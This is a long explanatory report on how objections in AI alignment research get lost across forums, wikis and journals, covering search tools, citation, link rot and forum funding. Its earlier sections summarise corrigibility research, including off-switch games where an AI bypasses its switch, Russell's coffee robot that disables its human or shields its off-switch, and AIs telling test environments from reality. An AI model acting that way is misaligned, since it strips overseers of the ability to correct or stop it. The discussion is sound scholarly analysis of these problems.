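If the AI always asks, the person does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An AI that wants exactly what the person wants should therefore sometimes bypass the switch. The paper also proves that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. This is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's argument, except that here the AI shares the person's goal, so its independence does no damage.

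Two papers from 2025 propose other ways to make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* aims to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game from Garber and colleagues by giving the AI a small set of specially chosen goals, including a variant of Turner's attainable utility penalty. *Corrigibility Transformation* modifies any goal an AI has so that the AI accepts updates. The paper does not rely on the off-switch result because that result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximize a person's utility, and making such an AI is an unsolved problem.

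Assistance games have become more practical. Alexander had also reported the complaint that nobody knew how to make a modern AI play one. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system called AssistanceZero was the first scalable method for solving such games, and it helped people in Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. This answers the complaint as Alexander put it, but not a narrower one that Yudkowsky made in the same exchange. He said that developers can only specify goals in environments they fully understand, and Minecraft is such an environment.

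The most recent paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), describes a robot that people can't correct even though the right goal is among those it considers. The robot helps someone build one of two block shapes. For shape A, the person's only good move is to put a block at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes people are simply getting on with the task will treat a side move as only twice as likely under A as under B. If it starts with a probability b for A, it ends with 2b / (1 + b) after seeing that move. When b is 0.3, the result is 0.46, so if the person wants A, the robot still expects B and finishes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top instead would only strengthen its belief in B.

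Their remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. A side move then clearly means A, since someone who wanted B could have used the top. With this method, a person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at first, but still can't steer it to a goal that isn't on the list, such as protecting the burial ground.

### What someone who reads only one piece would get wrong

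| What they read | Assumption that it questions | What they might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | People make no mistakes | Uncertainty makes any AI accept shutdown |
| *Problem of fully updated deference* | The AI's hypotheses include the right goal | Supporters of assistance games never replied |
| Carey | Programmers write the reward correctly | An AI without bugs will always defer |
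| Astral Codex Ten | The AI's hypotheses include the right goal | Nobody has built an AI that plays large assistance games |
| Garber and colleagues | People know everything the AI knows | Unequal knowledge is the only reason to bypass the switch |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | A robot can take people's actions at face value | Better inference from human actions solves the problem |

Readers can easily lose track of which proposal an objection was aimed at. Yudkowsky criticizes "moral uncertainty" in general, and a footnote on his page traces the problem to the analysis of a different shutdown scheme. Alexander presented the objection as a response to CHAI, and Russell complained that it misunderstood CHAI's proposal. The objection and Russell's complaint could both be right, because an argument against the general idea may not apply to the version its supporters defend.

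The assumption that fails can also get lost. The papers and posts in the table give different reasons why an AI might resist correction, and a remedy for one often does not address the others. The research survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarizes Carey's paper in one sentence, saying that an AI may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward "is not appropriately specified". That is accurate, but it doesn't mention that Carey's example was a sign error or that he proposed a separate shutdown module.

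Readers can also easily miss the replies. The wiki page still describes the state of research "as of 2017" and includes none of what Russell wrote in 2022. Someone who looks up the objection by name will find a strong argument and no sign that the other side answered it.

The hardest thing to recover is whether anyone changed their mind. In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky conceded two smaller points: that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, and that learning human preferences is progress compared with writing them all down. Two years later, Russell published a paper with a theorem about when an AI need not defer. Its reference list includes the Arbital page, with no date. The theorem assumes that the AI has the right goal, but the dispute was about what happens when it doesn't, so we can infer little from the paper about whether Russell changed his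 mind.

Researchers in other fields are no better at recording when they lose confidence in their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects 13 statements by psychologists who lost confidence in one of their findings, along with a survey across disciplines. The survey found that this was surprisingly common but rarely became public.

### Published rebuttals get lost too

Moving every objection into a journal would not solve the problem. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn studied seven well-known fisheries papers in *Nature* or *Science* that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323. The original papers averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals. At most about 11% of the citations of the originals could have come from papers that also cited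 a rebuttal of the same paper.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011) reports that citations of the original papers did not fall after the rebuttals appeared, and that only 5% were critical. Articles that did not cite the rebuttals accepted the original claims without criticism. Some that did cite a rebuttal implied that it agreed with the paper it rebutted.

Seven prominent papers from one field are a small sample, and citation counts are a poor measure of whether a rebuttal worked. Radicchi (2012) compared papers across thirteen major journals and other outlets and found that those with published comments were cited much more on average than those without. The most likely reason is that scientists tend to criticize papers that many people already read. The 5% figure is stronger evidence of a problem because it is based on what later authors wrote about the original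 papers.

Journals also make criticism hard to publish. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked 330 leading journals and found that 63% accepted critiques of their articles. In mathematics, only 2 of 15 did. Among journals that set limits, the median length limit was 1,000 words and the median deadline was 12 weeks after publication. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. Carey's paper came out ten months after *The Off-Switch Game*, and Alexander's essay almost six years after it, so both would have missed a 12-week deadline.

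Hardwicke and colleagues found that 39 of 2,066 articles (1.9%) in journals that accepted critiques linked to one. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques in the sample, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. So a journal may keep replies next to objections and still record few concessions.

Informal venues also produce criticism that would otherwise not exist. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* argues that a useful way to correct errors should take as little time and effort as possible. A comment or a wiki page takes much less of either than a paper does. The 2022 exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky is public only because a blogger who found the argument confusing wrote about it and published their answers. Readers can also ask for help, as one did on LessWrong in *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference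 correctly?*.

An objection that circulates without its replies can also make a proposal look more hopeless than it is. The 2020 post on obfuscated arguments refuted debate's original guarantee, but the 2025 protocol restored a guarantee for arguments that don't depend on every step being right. Researchers had also objected that robots that assume people are trying to teach them might do badly when people aren't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption, even when it is wrong, makes a robot more responsive to people's actions and so easier to steer. They tested this only in a simple block-building task, so the objection may still hold elsewhere.

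## Can a researcher find and cite an objection made in a comment?

Rohin Shah couldn't find an old comment objecting to one of Christiano's proposals, even though he knew the objection and roughly when someone had made it. A newcomer who wonders whether an AI could escape an impact penalty by building a helper would have a harder time, because they may not know that Armstrong and Turner argued about this in 2018 or that the word to search for is "subagent".

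### What search engines reach

LessWrong's search box covers comments as well as posts, but it depends heavily on matching words. General search engines work with web pages, and a comment shares its page with the post and the other replies. The comment's address is the post's address with a code at the end, so a search engine may treat it as another copy of the same page. A successful search usually leads to the thread, where the reader has to find the right comment, sometimes among hundreds.

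Google Scholar, the search engine for academic work, is stricter. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist mainly of scholarly articles, each with a title, an author, a date and its own page. The software can't properly index several papers on one page. A comment has an author and a date but no title, and it shares a page with other people's text. Even if Google Scholar indexed every post on LessWrong, it would not list the objections in the comments as separate works.

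Google Scholar has indexed some forum posts. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, a LessWrong discussion, one user reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum version of at least one of their posts. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same software, once counted about 48 indexed links from that forum, and another had noticed that the search results showed the wrong titles. The essayist Gwern got a personal website indexed by adding hidden labels for the title, author and date to each page, and thought LessWrong could generate the same labels automatically.

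A post can be in Google Scholar's index and still be hard to find. Citation count is an important factor in how Google Scholar ranks results, so a post that few papers cite will tend to appear low down, where few people will find and cite it. When an author changes a post that is already indexed, for example to add a concession, the new version usually takes six to nine months to appear in the index.

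Two LessWrong users have built tools that search by meaning instead of by exact words. The one in *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* takes the address of a LessWrong or Substack post and returns the 100 most similar documents. It splits each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, and averages those lists. It then compares two documents, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

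cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 for documents about the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging makes an objection inside a long post harder to find than the same objection in a comment. Suppose a post has 20 passages on 20 unrelated subjects, one of them about subagents. The post's similarity to a text about subagents is 1/√20, or about 0.22, while a comment only about subagents could score close to 1. The passages in a real post are more closely related, so the effect is smaller in practice.

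This tool leaves out any comment with a score below 5, so it includes 289,721 comments, about a third of the number in the May 2026 dataset of LessWrong. An objection that nobody noticed at the time is therefore likely to be missing. The public version also can't take questions in plain language.

The other tool, described in *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, does accept any text. When its creator pasted in a draft of the announcement, the top result was the announcement of the first tool, an overlap it should find. But it appears to search only posts, not comments. A third service, described in *Show LW*, searches LessWrong and research papers and is designed for use through an AI assistant.

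### Different words for the same objection

Even a complete index may not help if the searcher and the commenter use different words. Obfuscated arguments, for example, were once called the "long computation problem". A student might ask whether an AI will stop listening to people once it has worked out what they want. That is close to the problem of fully updated deference, but the question shares almost no words with that name.

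Comments are especially hard to match in a search because they are often very short and depend on the surrounding discussion. A reply such as "this still fails if the agent moves first" doesn't name the proposal or the assumption it objects to. Searching by meaning helps with synonyms, but it can't supply context that the comment leaves out. The tool that covers comments seems to process each short comment separately from its thread.

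The creator of that tool called LessWrong's current search methods "quite imprecise" and thought they might be slowing progress. Someone who builds a search tool has a reason to think so, but Shah's failed search is independent evidence. The creator also pointed out that many of the newest discussions take place among a small group of longtime members, and that the field has no standard curriculum where newcomers could learn the vocabulary.

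The best approach for a newcomer is probably to find one relevant post by any means and then follow the links. LessWrong's lists of incoming links help, but they miss any objection whose author didn't add a link, as happened with Armstrong's 2020 sequence.

### Indexes made by people

Readers can also use indexes compiled by hand. These avoid the vocabulary problem, at least partly, because someone who understood the material decided where it belonged.

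| Index | What it leads to | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong tags | Posts on a subject | In use |
| The LessWrong Review | Posts at least a year old, with new reviews underneath | Yearly; the next is due in December |
| Alignment Newsletter | Summaries of posts and papers, often with a critical opinion | No new issues since 2022 |
| Yearly "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety | Research agendas, with links to critiques of many of them | Latest known edition from December 2025 |
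| AISafety.info | Answers to beginners' questions | Team active around the start of the year |

The newsletter, which Shah founded, was probably the best of these for finding objections. It covered both the subagent objection and obfuscated arguments. But it stopped before Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange about assistance games later in 2022, and it has no entry for prover-estimator debate. The shallow reviews are the closest replacement because they list critiques next to the agenda they criticize. They can include only critiques that their compilers know about, and a short comment is easy to miss.

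Tags lead to posts, so someone who follows the tag for eliciting latent knowledge can find ARC's contest results but still has to read the comments to learn that ARC's published objection did not fit one of P's proposals. Users also nominate posts rather than comments for the annual Review. However, reviewers write their assessments as comments under the original post, so a late objection appears on the same page as the proposal, which is why Turner's comments on the flaws of his impact measure post are there.

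Academic-style bibliographies have had trouble handling forums. The compilers of one database of AI safety research said in 2020 that it contained 358 web items, including 161 from three forums (106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum). They called their selection of web items "pretty random". They would have needed a way to filter blog posts to cover them properly, and they suggested using votes and numbers of comments because Google Scholar didn't supply citation counts for these posts. This would help with popular posts but could miss a comment that gives a decisive counterexample and has few votes and no replies.

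### What a reference to a comment needs

A researcher who has found the comment may still have trouble citing it. An academic reference normally gives an author, a title, a date and a place where readers can find the work. Many papers also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers can redirect if the paper's web address changes. A comment has its own address but usually no DOI or formal title, and its author can edit it after someone has cited it. Web addresses can also stop working, so it is wise to save a copy.

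In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student who was using several LessWrong articles in a dissertation asked for help with a paragraph to justify citing the site. The student considered it snobbish to treat LessWrong as just another website. One person answered that it depends on the post, since some resemble primary sources and others resemble news reports, white papers or papers without peer review. That answer is more useful than a general defense of the site. A counterexample in a comment is a primary source for the fact that somebody made the argument, and readers can check the argument themselves, but a comment reporting an experiment needs more support.

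Users have asked several times for better tools. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* pointed out that MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, generates references to its pages while the two forums do not. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, replied that a button for producing references would be easy to add but only mildly useful unless Google Scholar and similar services also tracked the citations.

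Yalvacer, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, later made the same request. He said the missing tool was part of the reason policy reports largely ignore research on these sites. This is a guess, and anyone can write a reference by hand in a minute or two. Someone who could approve changes to the site's code offered to review and accept the feature if somebody wrote it. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that DOIs were important but noted that author names are awkward to cite because many people post under usernames. A reference to "TurnTrout" is accurate, but a reader may not connect it with Alex Turner's papers.

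Yalvacer's request also shows why shortform is hard to cite. The same page contains an unrelated note about the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, so a reference that gives only the page's address doesn't tell the reader which note to look at. A careful reference to a comment would name the commenter, the post and the date, give the comment's own address, and quote the relevant sentence in case the commenter later edits it.

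It is harder to get a forum post accepted as a source on Wikipedia than by an academic supervisor. The team behind LessWrong's review of 2018 posts had a "stretch goal" of making some of them acceptable to other institutions, and considered Wikipedia and Google Scholar. Gwern thought Wikipedia would never treat a post as reliable merely because it was on LessWrong, since anyone can post there. Gwern thought the best solution was to treat a good post as a first draft and publish a version somewhere with peer review.

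### From comment to post

An easier first step is to turn the comment into a post. One critic did this with a long reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. After another user suggested improvements to the formatting, the critic edited the comment and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, with links to the original comment and the suggestions. The post has a separate heading for each reason it disputes, so other people can find and cite a particular reply.

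One of these replies is to Yudkowsky's claim that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the first real attempt. The critic argued that developers control what an AI learns, so they could train it on data about a slightly false world, such as one with software vulnerabilities that don't exist. An AI that tried to exploit them would reveal its intentions without doing any damage. This works only if the AI can't tell the false world from the real one, and the 79% result is evidence that it can. That evidence isn't decisive, because the test used an ordinary model, while the critic imagined one trained in the false world from the beginning.

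Turning a comment into a post gives it a title and allows it to be tagged, but also separates the objection from the text it criticizes. Readers of Yudkowsky's list who don't notice the comment may never see the improved version on another site.

### Should forum posts become papers?

Some researchers want to put forum posts on arXiv, the free repository where most machine learning researchers share papers, often before peer review. The main argument is that more people outside the alignment community would read the work, build on it and cite it, and that each citation would attract more readers. Putting a paper there also makes it clearer who had an idea first. The researcher who made this case on LessWrong thought that only a minority of forum posts were suitable, and that some of these could be put on arXiv in less than an hour.

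Others found it much harder to get their work onto arXiv. One person submitted a PDF printout of a detailed post on grokking, in which a model that has memorized its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. arXiv rejected it as a "blog post". The author also paid someone about $200 to convert it to the format that academic papers use, but arXiv rejected that version too. Another researcher submitted a PDF of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, which arXiv rejected without explanation, and then put it in a different repository. arXiv has accepted other alignment work with fairly plain formatting, so the outcome is hard to predict.

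The best record of how long it takes to turn a forum post into a paper comes from Issa Rice and David Manheim, who converted Rice's post about agent foundations, a branch of theoretical alignment research. Rice guessed that he had written the post in less than 20 hours, not counting earlier reading and thinking. He logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim estimated that he had added another 20 to 60, which implies a total of 109 to 149 hours, and he put the total at about 150. By these estimates, the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

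Manheim thought a lot of that time was well spent because it went into adding text, figures and citations. He saw no real value in switching to a more scholarly style or adjusting page margins. An automatic PDF export, which a member of the LessWrong team had nearly finished before shelving it, would save only some of the formatting work.

Turning a post into a paper can also bring an objection into the paper. Manheim helped do this with a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimize for it. Manheim extended the post to cover points on which he disagreed with it. He estimated that the extension, diagrams and polishing took about 100 hours, on top of about 50 hours of earlier comments and discussion. When he described this, the paper had 57 citations.

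A researcher who studies the brain and AI safety argued that writing for machine learning conferences could cut some people's research output by half or more. He thought a blog post without the community's jargon could reach about as many outsiders and would take far less time. He had found neuroscientists willing to discuss his ideas by writing posts for them and emailing them directly. Manheim replied that few people were so active in contacting outsiders. He also argued that authors bear the burden of publishing while most of the benefit goes to others, so they publish less than would be best for the field.

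Manheim's argument is stronger for objections than for proposals. People who propose a method can expect some credit if others adopt it, but a critic may gain nothing from spending three weeks on a point that took a paragraph to make. A 60-word counterexample also rarely contains enough material for a paper. It would make more sense for someone to collect many objections to the same proposal, credit the commenters and publish them together.

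Distrust is also a problem, and formatting can't solve it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many academics long regarded the AI safety community as a fringe group, and that some still distrust LessWrong because it hosts speculative claims alongside technical work. David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers and were too busy. The first reason assumes that no one they don't already know has a useful objection.

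### What recent papers cite

Some alignment papers cite forum posts as ordinary references. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even when none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Part of their argument is that other sciences can correct their mistakes by trial and error, while a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They credit this point to a shortform note by Charlie Griffin. The reference gives the note's title, but the link leads to Griffin's whole shortform page.

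They also credit forum posts with an early discussion of correlated uncertainty. Ten papers that all suggest a system is safe are weaker evidence than they appear if they share a false assumption.

A count of three reference lists, made for this report, suggests how much citation practice varies. The prover-estimator entry is for the revised version of the 2025 paper.

| Paper | References | To LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | To a single comment or shortform note |
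|---|---|---|---|
| Bowkis and colleagues | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| Prover-estimator debate | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 159 | 8 | 1 |

Forum posts make up about 5% of the three papers' references, and none of the papers cites a reply in a comment thread. Three papers are far too few to represent the field, and two of them come from closely connected groups.

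For each of the eight forum references, at least one author of the post also wrote the paper that cites it, was thanked in that paper, or had previously written a paper with one of its authors. Griffin, for example, contributed substantially to the paper that cites his note. These citations show that researchers are willing to credit informal work, but they don't show that a stranger could have found it.

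The paper with no forum references is *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* by Großmann (2026), who is outside that circle. It argues that no method can guarantee alignment in general, and that aligned systems could still harm society through their interactions. Großmann cites several web pages by AI companies and nonprofits as well as academic papers. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he cites Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law. The idea in that paper began as a forum post and reached him after Manheim and Garrabrant turned it into a paper.

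Literature reviews can exclude forum work unintentionally. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They started with four papers, selected by expert judgment and for having more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations each. Then they used an academic search service to find 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of the four, sorted them by citation count and kept 94 that dealt seriously with values. They found that most of the 94 did not define values and used people's preferences instead.

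Selecting papers by citation count is a reasonable way to study influential ones, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that citations are only a weak measure of quality. But such a sample can't include comments and is unlikely to include forum posts, so it reflects the most cited papers better than it reflects what alignment researchers have argued about. It would miss the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell over whether an AI could learn human values, which took place on a wiki and a blog.

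Großmann's paper shows how the same gap can weaken a critic's case. He discusses methods for avoiding harmful side effects, citing a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, and objects that such methods are much harder to apply in open social environments than in controlled tests. He doesn't mention Armstrong's subagent objection, which is a more specific reason to doubt these methods and had been public for eight years.

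## Will the threads still be readable in twenty years?

Armstrong's subagent post was still online eight years after he published it. Many web pages don't last that long, and a forum thread survives only if somebody keeps the forum running or moves the thread elsewhere.

### How fast web pages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled just under a million web pages, about 90,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023. The pages came from the archives of Common Crawl, a service that regularly copies large parts of the web. When the researchers tried to open them in October 2023, a quarter no longer existed. The missing share was 8% for pages from 2023, about 20% for pages from 2021 and 38% for pages from 2013.

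Pages seem to disappear fastest when they are new. About a fifth are gone within two years and 38% within ten, so after the first two years about 3% of the remaining pages disappear each year. If that slower rate continued, about 45% of pages would last twenty years. This estimate is rough because it treats pages from different years as if they were the same pages at different ages.

Pages that people choose to cite may last a little better. Pew checked just over a million reference links on 50,000 English Wikipedia pages and found that 11% were dead. Most of the Wikipedia pages have several references, so 54% had at least one dead link. But Pew counted a linked page as dead only if it returned a definite error. A page that still loaded but with different text counted as live, although it would be no more use to a reader looking for the original argument.

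Studies of academic papers have measured how often cited web pages disappear or change. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein et al., 2014) examined over a million web references in more than 3.5 million articles from 1997 to 2012. Among articles that cited any web page, seven in ten suffered from reference rot. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones et al., 2016) compared live pages with archived copies from around the time of citation and found that the content had changed in over three-quarters of cases.

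Tweets are the closest thing to forum comments in these figures. Pew followed nearly five million tweets from the spring of 2023, and 18% were no longer publicly visible within about three months. The share was lower for replies, at 12%. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days, so an archive that copies a discussion a week later will miss many of the posts that disappear. Recorded deletions are much rarer among the LessWrong comments in the May 2026 dataset.

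Nearly two-thirds of the missing web pages in Pew's main sample were on sites that still worked. Forums tend to lose few pages individually because all their pages come from one database, but a single failure can remove the whole forum.

### Venues that closed

MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a site for technical discussion of the problems on the institute's research agenda. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, by 2018 the site's design had made it difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. That October, when the forum was about three and a half years old, Habryka announced that the Alignment Forum would replace it within weeks. His team and MIRI had copied all the content to the new site and promised to redirect every old address to the matching page.

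Forwarding works only while somebody renews the old domain name and runs the server that redirects visitors. A paper that cites the old forum needs both the old and new addresses to work, and the people who maintain the new site may not notice when the old domain lapses.

LessWrong declined before the present team took over. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit led by Habryka that runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, counts reviving the site among its main achievements. When the team replaced the original software, users worried about old links, and one asked for a public copy of the old database. A team member answered that the team had tried hard not to break incoming links and was watching the old site's traffic for any it had missed.

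Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky set out the problem of fully updated deference, decayed more slowly. Its founders had imagined it as a successor to Wikipedia but gave up the project in 2017. In its last few years, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the LessWrong team and MIRI moved the public pages to LessWrong in 2025, including around a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The team planned to redirect the old addresses once Yudkowsky approved.

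Arbital's text survived the import better than its structure did. Its suggested reading orders and lists of prerequisites remain only on the imported pages, and nobody can add to them. The team rebuilt a feature that let readers attach probabilities to a claim. LessWrong had already lost a similar feature, which relied on an outside organization called Ought. When Ought shut down the service, the team imported the existing questions and predictions and froze them.

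The move also changed how someone can object to a page. One user who wanted to dispute an argument about instrumental goals clicked the comment button and got a box for asking questions and proposing changes. A team member agreed that the box's wording was too narrow, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages because many would go out of date. The move preserved Arbital's "lenses", tabs that let a second author write a rival version of a page without changing the original. Readers' votes decide the order of the tabs. Someone could use a lens to put Russell's 2022 reply beside Yudkowsky's objection.

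### The coffee robot

Russell's best-known counterexample comes from an argument on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had linked to an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive.

Russell answered with a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of each result and the rewards. The robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. There is a person in the model who might switch the robot off, and a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person would stop the robot with probability p, then:

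- leaving the button alone is worth 1 − p
- pressing it is worth 1

For any p above zero, the best plan includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no survival instinct or desire for power. Russell said the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun replied that self-preservation stops mattering once the robot has delivered the coffee. That is true, but by then the robot has already harmed the person. His better reply was that only very foolish designers would omit a term protecting people from the objective. Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful. If pressing the button carries a chance r that someone retaliates and stops the robot, pressing is worth 1 − r, and the robot presses it only when r is smaller than p.

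Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. This suggestion supports Russell's case more than Zador's. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 1,000 for harming anyone, and p is 0.01. Pressing the button is now worth −999, but the force field harms nobody and is worth 1, compared with 0.99 for leaving the switch exposed. The penalty protects the person but still produces a robot that nobody can turn off, which Russell pointed out was one of the things researchers were trying to prevent.

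The counterexample refutes the claim that a machine will seek to preserve itself only if somebody builds in an instinct to do so, but not LeCun's other claim, that designers can notice and correct bad objectives. Russell's evidence on the second claim was Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and Russell replied that it had therefore given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute came down to how sure one had to be of a fix. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance but Russell would not.

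This debate is easy to read today because a LessWrong user copied it into a post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, "for posterity". The user improved the formatting, fixed some typos and offered to make edits for anyone quoted. Readers of the copy can't tell which words have changed. Parlons Futur, a French website, has another copy with the same wording at the end of Russell's counterexample, but it may have been taken from the LessWrong post.

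The copy also let people assess the argument later. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, written for LessWrong's annual review of old posts, judged the exchange historically important but not very illuminating. The reviewer thought that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that the participants were confused about what they were disputing. A newcomer who found only the exchange could be confused in the same way.

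Facebook threads, Arbital pages and the older forum's posts are now all on sites that Lightcone runs. This was fortunate in each case, but one organization's failure could affect them all.

### What the forums cost

Lightcone has limited funds. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and Lightcone's net spending in 2025 was $3.1 million. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and the other projects, about $0.4 million covered Lighthaven's losses, and the remaining $1 million was interest on the campus that Lightcone had put off paying in 2024.

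In late 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It told donors it needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026. It could survive on as little as $1.4 million by mortgaging a property, but with less than that it expected to shut down and sell Lighthaven. Habryka said he would make sure LessWrong's content ended up somewhere suitable, but he didn't expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget.

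By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 toward the $2 million goal. That is barely more than Lightcone needs to survive, although the page counts only gifts made through one donation service. Lightcone depends mainly on private donors because several large foundations that used to support it no longer can or will. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, its main remaining institutional funder, offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million raised, up to $325,000.

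Advertising couldn't replace the donations. LessWrong gets around 20 million page views a year, and at $2 per thousand views, ads would bring in $40,000. The site costs more than $1 million a year.

A newer source of income may help. In 2026 Lightcone opened a platform that helps wealthy donors find projects and share the cost of funding them. The blogger Zvi reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the platform keeps 3% of the money and would distribute around $20 million in its first round. The fee would be about $600,000, close to a third of Lightcone's yearly target, though some of it has to pay for running the platform. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* confirms that the first round's grants have been decided.

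Annual fundraising is a fragile basis for a permanent record. An organization with a 97% chance of covering its costs in any one year has only a 54% chance of covering them twenty years in a row. The threads wouldn't necessarily disappear if Lightcone failed, since the older forum and Arbital both outlived the projects that produced them. A frozen copy of the old discussions would also cost far less than LessWrong does, because most of LessWrong's budget goes into developing and moderating an active community. But someone would have to maintain the copy, and the LessWrong team carried out both earlier rescues.

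### A forum with one engineer

The Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts some of the same arguments, shows what happens when a site's staff shrinks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs it. In 2025 CEA's online team described three cheaper ways to do so:

- stop building features and only keep the site working
- let it become a bulletin board where organizations post news, with little discussion or moderation
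- close it and move the community to Reddit, which would remove the cost of hosting

The team was discussing possibilities and did not change its plans. It called the first option plausible and the other two very unlikely, because those two would risk the whole community to save about three salaries. A commenter noted that a move to Reddit would make the old material harder to find even if it stayed online. Another suggested that volunteers could maintain the open-source software. Someone with experience of such projects replied that volunteers rarely stay to do long-term maintenance.

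CEA has since cut back anyway, and the forum's staff fell from about five full-time positions to two during 2025 and to a little over one and a half in 2026. Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the equivalent of less than one full-time engineer was moving the site to entirely new code. The old code was slow to fix, expensive to host and prone to crashes, partly because of programs that copy the site in bulk. By then he had replaced the pages that received just over 80% of the traffic, and he expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months. He estimated that the move would eventually save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year.

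Users quickly found things that the change had broken. The new software treated the dollar signs in one comment as mathematical notation and scrambled part of the text. The team repaired it after the comment's author reported the problem. The "next post" buttons vanished from the bottom of posts in a series. The tool for copying a post to LessWrong stopped working, and a user traced the likely cause with an AI model's help. None of these faults destroyed anything, but similar damage to old comments may go unreported because many of their authors left years ago.

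Until recently the two forums used the same code, so a repair to one could help the other. LessWrong completed its own conversion in 2025, which took about eight months of staff time, and the two teams now maintain separate software.

### What goes missing while the site still works

A thread can lose part of its meaning while it is still online. The list of comments at the top of *Raemon's Shortform* (2017), a page of brief notes by a member of the LessWrong team, includes two entries marked "[comment deleted]" and four whose author appears as "[anonymous]". Replies to the deleted comments remain, but readers can't see what they were answering. The arguments in the anonymous comments survive, but nobody can credit their authors or ask what they meant.

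Edits do similar damage but are harder to notice. Turner later fixed a sentence that a commenter had complained about, and readers can follow the complaint only because the commenter quoted the sentence. Moderators can also move comments. One comment under the copied Facebook debate began on the Alignment Forum and is now visible only on LessWrong. Someone on the team once mentioned the possibility of shutting down the Alignment Forum completely. Its posts would still be on LessWrong, but links to the Alignment Forum would need forwarding too.

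Shared documents are the part of the record most likely to become unreadable. Some readers already can't open the early document on obfuscated arguments, and ARC's original report and Barnes's notes on the 2025 protocol could become inaccessible too. Each depends on one owner's account and sharing settings, and LessWrong's staff can't repair the link if either changes.

### Who has copies

Several people and organizations keep copies of this material.

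| Copy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GreaterWrong, another way to read LessWrong and the EA Forum | Current posts and comments | It takes them from the forums' own servers |
| Mirrors of Arbital | Pages that loaded when Arbital didn't | Many features are missing |
| Internet Archive | Snapshots of single pages on particular dates | Some forum pages don't display |
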